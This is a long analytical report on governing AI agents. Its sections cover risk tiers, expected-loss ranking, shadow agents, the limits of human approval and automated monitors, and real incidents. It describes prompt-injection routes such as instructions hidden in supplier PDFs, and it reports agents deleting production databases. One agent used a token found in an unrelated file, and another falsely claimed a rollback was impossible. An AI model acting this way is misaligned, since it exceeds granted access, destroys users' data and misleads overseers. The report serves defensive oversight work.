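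The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads suppliers' PDFs, handles bank details and sends money. Having clerks approve every payment would satisfy both versions of the rule but take 33 hours of work a day. Under Meta's version, the manufacturer could instead use ordinary code that releases a payment only if it matches an approved order and goes to the account already on file. An instruction hidden in a PDF could then no longer redirect the money. The AEPD mentions only human supervision for this case, so a company that relies on code should record why it considers the check adequate.

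Even the meeting summariser can break the rule if it reads chat messages from outside guests, listens to confidential discussions and emails its summaries automatically. A guest could then use the chat to try to have a summary sent elsewhere. This is easy to fix. The software can restrict recipients to the people invited to that part of the meeting, or the organiser can approve each summary before it goes out.

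However, following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. The legal assistant reads only internal documents and does nothing but answer colleagues, yet it leaked a personnel memo. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and adds that companies must also consider whether the data are accurate, unbiased and no more than the task needs. The rule is therefore best used as a condition for launching any agent, and how closely to watch the agent afterwards is a separate decision.

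### Ranking by expected loss

The simplest way to compare agents by the yearly cost of their failures is to multiply each agent's runs per year by its failure rate and its average cost per failure. The figures here are invented.

| Agent | Runs a year | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 50,000 | 2% | €1 | €1,000 |
| Recruitment agent | 5,000 | 3% | €50 | €7,500 |
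| Supplier-records agent | 4,000 | 0.001% | €500,000 | €20,000 |
| Invoice agent | 500,000 | 0.1% | €400 | €200,000 |

The summariser fails 20 times as often as the invoice agent but costs the company 200 times less. A company that ranked its agents by failure rate would monitor the summariser more closely, even though the invoice agent warrants more oversight.

The company should use a pessimistic failure rate in this formula, one that assumes something has gone wrong, rather than simply the rate measured in the latest tests. If tests put the invoice agent's failure rate at 0.01%, its expected loss falls to €20,000 a year, and the company might stop monitoring it. If the rate then drifts to 1%, the loss rises to €2 million a year, and without monitoring the company may not notice.

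The recruitment agent's €7,500 is misleading for a different reason. Each failure is a qualified applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects, and €50 is roughly what the manufacturer loses by interviewing someone slightly worse. The 150 people wrongly rejected each year lose much more, and if most of them belong to one group, the manufacturer may be breaking discrimination law. If the manufacturer included their losses in the formula at €1,500 per applicant, the recruitment agent would rank above the invoice agent, but at €500 it would rank below. There is no accepted way to choose between those figures, so the ranking would depend on who chose the figure. It is better to give the closest oversight to every agent that materially affects decisions about people's rights, whatever the formula's result. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a good starting point for finding these agents.

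Averages also hide rare catastrophes. The supplier-records agent makes 4,000 changes a year, and on average one change in 100,000 sends a major supplier's payments to a criminal, at a cost of €500,000. The average loss is €20,000 a year, but the company loses nothing in about 96% of years and at least €500,000 in the others, which a small company might not survive.

The estimate of one in 100,000 is also little more than a guess. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take 300,000 changes without an error, or 75 years of this agent's work. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the expected loss equals the invoice agent's. Since the manufacturer can't measure the most important number, the error rate, it should rank the agent by the €500,000.

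### Three tiers

These problems suggest sorting agents into tiers by several conditions, and placing each agent in the highest tier for which it meets any condition. A combined score would be worse, because an agent capable of a catastrophic action could score low if it rarely ran.

| Tier | Conditions for the manufacturer's agents | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Could lose over €100,000 before an independent check; or affects people's rights or safety; or has an expected loss above €50,000 a year | Checks before consequential actions; daily comparison of results with the facts; a response to alerts the same day; human approval of the gravest actions |
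| Middle | Can read confidential data; or has an expected loss of €5,000 to €50,000 a year | Automatic alerts that somebody reviews weekly; a monthly sample of traces; a test of access rights every three months |
| Bottom | All other agents | Logs, access limits, a spending limit and a named owner; occasional random audits |

Agents in every tier are still validated as prototypes and before production, and their tests run again after each change. The invoice, recruitment and supplier-records agents are in the top tier. The legal assistant is in the middle tier because it can read confidential files. The summariser is also in the middle tier if it attends confidential meetings; otherwise it is in the bottom tier.

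A larger company would choose higher amounts. It should choose them before ranking its agents and not raise them merely because the top tier becomes too expensive. If too many agents qualify, the company can hire more reviewers or reduce what some of the agents can do. An agent restricted to drafting changes to supplier records, for instance, no longer needs the top tier.

A company can also rank the actions within one agent's job. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, does this for IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Ranking actions takes more work than ranking agents, but staff then don't have to watch hundreds of harmless actions because of one dangerous one.

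### Low-ranked agents can fail together

Suppose 180 of the manufacturer's agents are in the bottom tier and each has an expected loss of €1,000 a year. Their combined expected loss is €180,000 a year, almost as much as the invoice agent's. If most of them use the same language model, a bad update could raise their failure rates from 2% to 10% on the same day. Each agent would then lose about €100 a week, too little for its owner to notice, but the company would lose more than €17,000 a week.

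This is the best argument against leaving low-ranked agents unwatched, but the company can answer it by monitoring the tier as a whole. A clerk could read 100 runs a week drawn at random from all 180 agents, which would take five hours at three minutes per run. She would find about two failures in a normal week and about ten after the bad update. The sample is far too small to detect a fault in a single agent, but a single bottom-tier agent can't do much damage.

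The company also needs to limit the total risk from its agents. Kaptein and colleagues propose a "risk budget" that caps the expected number of rule-breaking tasks across all of an organisation's agents. Their formula counts every violation equally, though they note that the cost of each violation is easy to add. A manager who wants to launch 50 more low-risk agents would then have to show that the company can afford their combined losses.

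### Harmless agents can form a harmful chain

Ranking agents one by one also misses what they do together. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank has one agent that advises on company deals and another that trades, and the law requires a barrier between advisory and trading information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help. Each stays within its permissions, but restricted information may have crossed the barrier.

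The manufacturer could have a similar problem with its summariser. A guest at a meeting mentions that her company has a new bank account. The summariser includes this in its summary, which it saves to an internal folder. The supplier-records agent reads that folder, treats the summary as internal information and changes the account. Untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action are spread across two agents, so checking each agent against the rule of 2 could miss the combination.

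The company can apply the rule to the whole chain instead. It can also give a low-ranked agent the same tier as any agent that acts on its output. In a company where most agents exchange information, that could put nearly all of them in the top tier, so the company also needs to stop some agents from acting on others' output. If the supplier-records agent accepts new bank details only from a form that a clerk has confirmed by telephone, the summariser can stay in its current tier.

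### Ranks go out of date, and some start too low

In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

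The scenario is invented, but it shows two ways a rank can become too low. A new permission is the easier of the two to catch. In the system Kaptein and colleagues propose, a program computes a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition before each task. If somebody has edited the instructions or added a tool, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent can't start until its owner registers it again, when the company can also update its rank.

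An agent's fingerprint will not change when other agents start using its output, or when its workload grows from 100 runs a day to 10,000. The company should therefore count each agent's runs and list the systems that read its output. It can rank an agent again when the count or the list changes greatly, and check all ranks once a year.

Owners also have a reason to understate risk, since a low rank means a faster launch and less work later. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees that IMDA cites as an example, sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels get a quick, light review, while the highest requires software that enforces MSD's rules on the agent's actions while it runs. This is sensible, but a team with a deadline will be tempted to describe its agent as simpler than it is.

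The best defence against owners understating risk is to rely on facts they can't easily change. The access system records whether an agent can send email, and the logs record how often it runs. Someone outside the team should also re-rank a random sample of agents. If owners have understated the risk of 18 of the 180 bottom-tier agents, an audit of 20 has an 89% chance of finding at least one. It will find only about two on average, so it mainly shows whether understatement is common enough to justify checking the rest.

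### Agents nobody registered

An unregistered agent has no tier. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of organisations had found previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% said they were highly confident that they could see what was running. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts any organisation that found at least one unknown agent "or workflow" in the 82%, so a company that found one forgotten script counts the same as one that found 500 agents.

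Other surveys with commercial backing had similar findings. Dataconomy reports that three-quarters of 235 security chiefs had found unauthorised AI tools with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) cites research by the security company Malwarebytes in which 30% of the companies that expected to find five or fewer AI tools had at least 16.

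Official statistics show much lower use of agents. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agents, which is about 1% of all businesses. Use of AI is growing quickly, so the share may now be higher. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, with an average of 1.6 AI tools each. The law firm CMS says that 55% of employees use AI for work or education. The 35% and 55% figures measure different things, but they are consistent with many people using AI without their employers' knowledge.

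None of these surveys counts how many agents a typical company has. The vendors mostly surveyed organisations with security staff, while the official surveys include many small firms with no agents, so both could be roughly right. The evidence is good enough to conclude that a company with many agents probably doesn't know about all of them, but not to estimate how many it has overlooked.

A company therefore has to search for its own agents. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend comparing the code that creates agents, records of running software, and the credentials the company has issued. The discrepancies are the most useful result. An agent that exists in code but never runs is harmless, but a running program with a valid credential and no matching code needs immediate attention. They have built this as separate software but not yet added it to their running system, so its effectiveness is unproven.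 The manufacturer could also use a simpler source and search its bills and expense claims for payments to AI companies.

The agents found in the search go into an inventory. Nannini and colleagues consider keeping this inventory the basic task for anyone who supplies agents in the EU, and want it to cover each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. To support the ranking, each entry should also include the number of runs, the systems that use the output, the agent's tier and the date of the last ranking. The inventory must also record which agents have been retired. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for shutting agents down.

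Searches will still miss some agents, such as one an employee runs under her own login, because its actions look like hers in the logs. The manufacturer can limit the damage by blocking any program without a registered identity from connecting to the bank and the supplier records, though an agent that works through her screen could still do whatever she can. It should also make registration quick, because Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if registration becomes a bottleneck, people will skip it or run their agents outside the controls. A five-minute form that automatically places harmless agents in the lowest tier would probably bring more of them into the inventory than a three-week review.

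## Can people keep up with the agents they oversee?

Every agent in the manufacturer's top tier has a named person who responds to its alerts and approves its most serious actions. This protects the company only if that person notices when something is wrong. In experiments, people who review automated work miss many errors and are often confident that they haven't.

### What an overseer needs

A clerk overseeing an AI agent can stop a wrong payment if she has time to look at the evidence, understands invoices and the agent well enough to recognise a mistake, has the authority to refuse, and gets the request before the money leaves. She needs all four, because even an expert with unlimited time cannot stop a transfer that the bank has already made.

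According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, similarly groups the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight by three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk who knows about automation bias may still approve payments too quickly if her manager complains about every late one.

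### The approval load

A clerk needs about a minute to compare an invoice with its order, or about three minutes if she also opens the supplier's correspondence and checks the bank details.

| Payments a person approves each day | At one minute each | At three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 33 hours | 100 hours |
| The riskiest 20% (400) | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| The riskiest 5% (100) | 1.7 hours | 5 hours |

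Carefully approving all 2,000 payments a day would take more than twelve full-time clerks. If the manufacturer gave the job to one clerk, she would have 14 seconds per payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through. Oversight would still look excellent in the records, which would show 2,000 approvals a day and no backlog.

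Having a clerk review only the riskiest 5% of payments is far more efficient if the company can rank payments reasonably well. Suppose two payments a day are wrong, the riskiest 5% contain 60% of them, and the clerk spots 80% of the wrong payments she sees. In five hours she catches about one a day. Reviewing the other 1,900 payments would take another 95 hours and catch about 0.6 more, and only if she stayed equally attentive throughout. About one in 83 of the riskiest payments would be wrong, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed them all, so she would also have more reason to keep looking.

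If the ranking were no better than chance, the same five hours of checking would catch only one wrong payment every twelve or thirteen days.

### What reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

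Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, but some of that time presumably went into repairing the code.

The researchers also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, the extra care people take after a visible failure may fade after a single correct task.

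Medical studies have found similar problems among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and on those the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

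Other experiments report much lower figures, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. The 560 include assessments where the system was right, so 7% is not the rate at which experts followed bad advice. In another 29 assessments, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

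Some laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In those four, experts did tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online participants who had little reason to care about the answer. An experienced accounts clerk may therefore do better than these participants, but the manufacturer shouldn't count on it, because the radiologists were also experts doing a realistic task.

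### How people supervise a coding agent

The largest body of data on real supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how its users changed with experience. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of independent work), compared with 5% for new users.

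Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

By August, Anthropic had concluded that asking users for approval wasn't working well. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most commands are harmless, so the company paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly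 dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it happens, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

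Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make the automated check its default, which it did that month. The testers also worked in an environment where their own files weren't at risk, and people may take more care when they are. Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their method, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

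### What coding data can show about other work

Coding data can show how people respond to a long series of similar requests and how strongly a product's default settings affect them, but not what share of wrong payments an accounts clerk would catch. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Payments are harder to reverse, and a forged invoice may look genuine. Anthropic cautions that supervision may develop more slowly or differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

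The clerk also has some advantages over a programmer. She compares familiar kinds of documents, while a programmer may have to judge an unfamiliar command in the middle of other work. Reviewing is her job, so requests don't interrupt other work.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are broader but less detailed. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. About half the calls came from software engineering. The manufacturer can't get its catch rate from any of these data and will have to measure it.

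### Who takes the blame

If people can't reliably catch an agent's errors, a rule that requires their approval may do little except determine who gets blamed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. Green also argued that relying on this checking makes governments feel safe using faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it.

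In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes this transfer of responsibility to a person who had little control over what an automated system did. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains the term: a car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the nearest operator to take the blame. A clerk with 14 seconds per payment is in this position. After a forged invoice gets through, the log will contain her name and the time of her approval, but not the name of the manager who decided that one clerk was enough.

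Fink says that civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence. She still sees value in oversight, and thinks it works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and gives people tasks they can do well, which don't include double-checking an algorithm's accuracy.

Green's evidence fits some agents better than others. Much of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can check such a prediction when the decision is made, and Green reports that judges who override the algorithms often do so in harmful or racially biased ways. Recruiters who override an agent's scores could also add their own biases. Invoices are easier to check because the order, the delivery record and the bank details usually show whether a payment is right, so a clerk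 with enough time has a much better chance of spotting an error than a judge does.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, public agencies justify in writing that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, then submit this justification to public review. Private companies have no equivalent public review, but they can apply the central idea by treating human approval as a control only after testing whether it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments with real overseers. Only an experiment can show whether overseers press a stop button in time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

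### Why keep people involved

Accountability is one reason to keep people overseeing agents, despite the risk of scapegoating. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies it as one of the main claims for human oversight in research on fairness, along with correcting bias and error. A named person can answer to a supplier, a court or a regulator for what an agent did, which the agent can't do itself. That person should have real power over the system. For the invoice agent, that is the head of accounts payable, who can change the agent's limits and the number of clerks.

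People affected by a decision also need someone to contest it with. Fink says people are better at hearing such challenges, which she calls providing the "ear", than at checking outputs. An applicant the recruitment agent rejected might explain that it misread a foreign degree. The recruiter then has a specific question to investigate and a person with a strong interest in the answer, which is much better than scanning 500 scores for something odd. Green warns, however, that a right to request review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that many won't know how to use it. The company should therefore also review a sample of rejections that nobody has contested.

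Finally, people can refuse to continue when a situation looks strange. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate users, such as by hiding terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They mostly succeeded by being cautious and ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and eight of them said they switched back and forth and often missed actions.

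### Choosing what has to wait

For many agents, requiring human approval before every irreversible action would take little of reviewers' time. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals a day.

The invoice agent makes 2,000 payments a day, so the manufacturer first has to reduce the number of irreversible actions. It could hold all payments in a queue until six in the evening. Until then, anyone could cancel a payment at no cost, and ordinary code could compare the whole queue with the approved orders. A clerk would then approve only the riskiest 5%, in any order. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer, which rarely matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

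A held payment also shouldn't stop unrelated work. If the clerk questions one invoice for €40,000, the agent can carry on with other suppliers. But if she doubts that the supplier's bank details are genuine, the software should hold every payment to that account, because they all depend on the answer. To decide this in advance, a company needs a list of which actions depend on which facts. Without it, the company will face pressure to approve quickly, since each delay blocks unrelated work.

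Claude Code's automated check shows that such partial stops are practical. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person. A lower limit would be sensible for payments, because repeated attempts to find another way to pay a suspicious invoice are already a sign that something is wrong.

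### What to ask and what to show

A good approval request is short and contains the facts needed to decide. For the invoice that bills for 120 units against an order for 100, the clerk should see both numbers, the sentence in which the buyer raised the order, and a link to the full message. Refusing must also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a six-field form, the company will get too many approvals.

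Better displays save time, but little evidence shows that they improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the usual step-by-step record tedious and missed small errors that mattered. In one run, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

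The clerk should therefore see the original documents, not just the agent's account of them. She could also record her own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. This won't solve the problem, because the pathology experts made their own estimates first and some still abandoned correct ones.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, so the figures don't prove that people are good at spotting dangerous plans. The agent may also depart from a plan after someone approves it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits beforehand, plan together with the agent, watch it live and review its work later, so approving a plan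 is only part of their supervision. For the invoice agent, plan approval would suit unusual batches. If a supplier merges with another and 60 invoices arrive under a new name, a clerk could approve one way of handling them all instead of making 60 decisions.

### Automated first review

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its results stayed the same however long the session lasted. It can check every action and send a person only those it can't settle. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, recommends such a system, in which software scores every action and people see only the riskiest. The post promotes a tool for this, but the argument makes sense on its own, because a review queue that contains everything is little better than no queue.

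Automated review also misses dangerous actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

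If people see only what the automated reviewer flags, they can't catch what it misses. The manufacturer should add a few randomly chosen payments to the clerk's queue without marking which ones they are. It should also send her all payments of certain kinds, such as the first payment to any new account, regardless of their score.

### Testing the reviewers

The manufacturer can seed errors to measure how well its clerks check payments, as Anthropic did to test its 1,053 participants. A program adds five doctored requests a day to the clerk's 100 real ones. One might have a changed account number, and another might be for a delivery that never arrived. The program blocks these payments even if she approves them, so no money is at risk. Checking the doctored requests takes her 15 minutes a day.

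After 20 working days, she has seen 100 seeded errors. If she caught 80, her true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. Her catch rate can't be worked out from her ordinary rejection rate, which also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Seeding errors is probably the most direct way to carry out the audits of human oversight that IMDA recommends.

Seeding errors may also keep reviewers alert, since about 6% of the requests would be wrong instead of about 1%. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a visible failure fades quickly, so the program should tell the clerk at once when she misses a seeded error. The errors need to vary, or she will learn to recognise the seeded ones instead of checking payments. None of these studies tested whether regular seeding improves performance over months.

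The company should tell clerks that it seeds errors and use the results mainly to judge the workload. If every clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 50% in the afternoon, the problem is the schedule, and punishing individual clerks for it would recreate the moral crumple zone.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as machines take over routine work, operators lose the practice they need when the machine fails. A clerk who has approved payments for two years may have forgotten how to trace a disputed delivery, and new clerks may never learn.

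The position paper recommends pauses that make people think, training in recognising fatigue, rotation between tasks, and work that preserves people's skills. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. The case for rotation rests mainly on evidence that attention declines, such as the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. That evidence supports splitting the 100 daily approvals into short sessions or between two clerks, although nobody has established the best session length for approving payments.

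Evidence on training is mixed. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may West Point's selective admissions. The cadets weren't similarly more willing to follow correct advice. Specific feedback looks more promising than general warnings. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of that improvement.

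To keep their skills, each clerk could process 20 invoices a week by hand without seeing the agent's decisions. At five minutes per invoice, this would take less than two hours. It would also give the manufacturer an independent check on the agent, because every disagreement is either a clerk's mistake or the agent's.

### When watching is enough

On-the-loop supervision is enough when the person watching can notice and stop a problem before it does serious damage. This depends on the agent's speed as much as on her attention. The invoice agent pays out €3 million in an eight-hour day, or €375,000 an hour. If payments leave immediately and she takes 20 minutes to respond to an alert, up to €125,000 will be gone. If payments are held in the evening queue, the same response loses no money. Watching is therefore enough for most invoices, but not for changes to suppliers' bank details, where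 a single action could cost €500,000.

A person overseeing agents also needs a complete record. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, imagines two companies that would both say they have a human on the loop. At each, an agent repairs a network fault at night without telling anyone. The first company's agent works within fixed limits, and in the morning a person reviews a summary linked to every change. The second company's agent also makes three other changes that are broader than intended. Its constraints didn't require it to flag them, and the person who reads its logs assumes all is well.

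Monitoring is enough for the meeting summariser, provided that software restricts who can receive the summaries. The recruitment agent is a harder case because its mistakes are easy to miss. A recruiter can reopen a rejected application until someone fills the vacancy, but only if somebody finds the mistake, and rejected applicants rarely know that there was one. As Green notes, the GDPR also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, though a purely nominal human role may be enough to escape the restriction. The manufacturer should have a recruiter make the final decision on each rejection, with enough time to read the application. At five minutes each, 5,000 applications a year would take about 417 hours, or roughly a quarter of one recruiter's working year.

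## What do known failures and company practice show?

The invoice agent's mistakes are invented, but company statements and news reports describe real failures in enough detail to ask which safeguards would have helped. The five examined here are two deleted databases, an outage, a leak caused by an agent's bad advice, and a theft in which the attackers used the victim's AI tool.

### Two deleted databases

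In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database holding live data during what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI. The agent could write code and change the database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

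The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. His posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that the rollback worked. He made the loss public on 18 July, but it is unclear how long he took to notice it.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent's account is poor evidence of the cause, especially since it had just been wrong about the rollback. Its access to production data is a better explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

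The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy used for testing) when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

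Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. By the next morning, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that every Railway token had practically unlimited powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete a production volume and that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since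 extended the delay to commands sent by software.

According to Crane, the first reply from Railway's chief executive included "We have evals [tests] for this." Railway does test its own agent continuously, but PocketOS's agent reached the database through an older connection that lacked the same protections. Tests that cover only the tools a company has given its agent will miss what the agent can do with credentials it finds.

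### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. It is unclear how soon the engineers noticed.

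Amazon disputes this and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. It also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are compatible. A misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have caused the same outage. But an agent chooses its own steps, so overly broad permissions are riskier for an agent than for a script that runs fixed steps. Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

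### Advice that people followed

An AI agent at Meta caused a serious security incident in March 2026 just by posting a wrong answer on a company forum. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an engineer used the internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its reply without approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

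Meta's spokesperson also stressed that the agent only answered a question and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. She said the engineer who acted on the answer would have avoided the incident by checking further. That is probably true, but it also means that a person had the chance to prevent the damage and did not.

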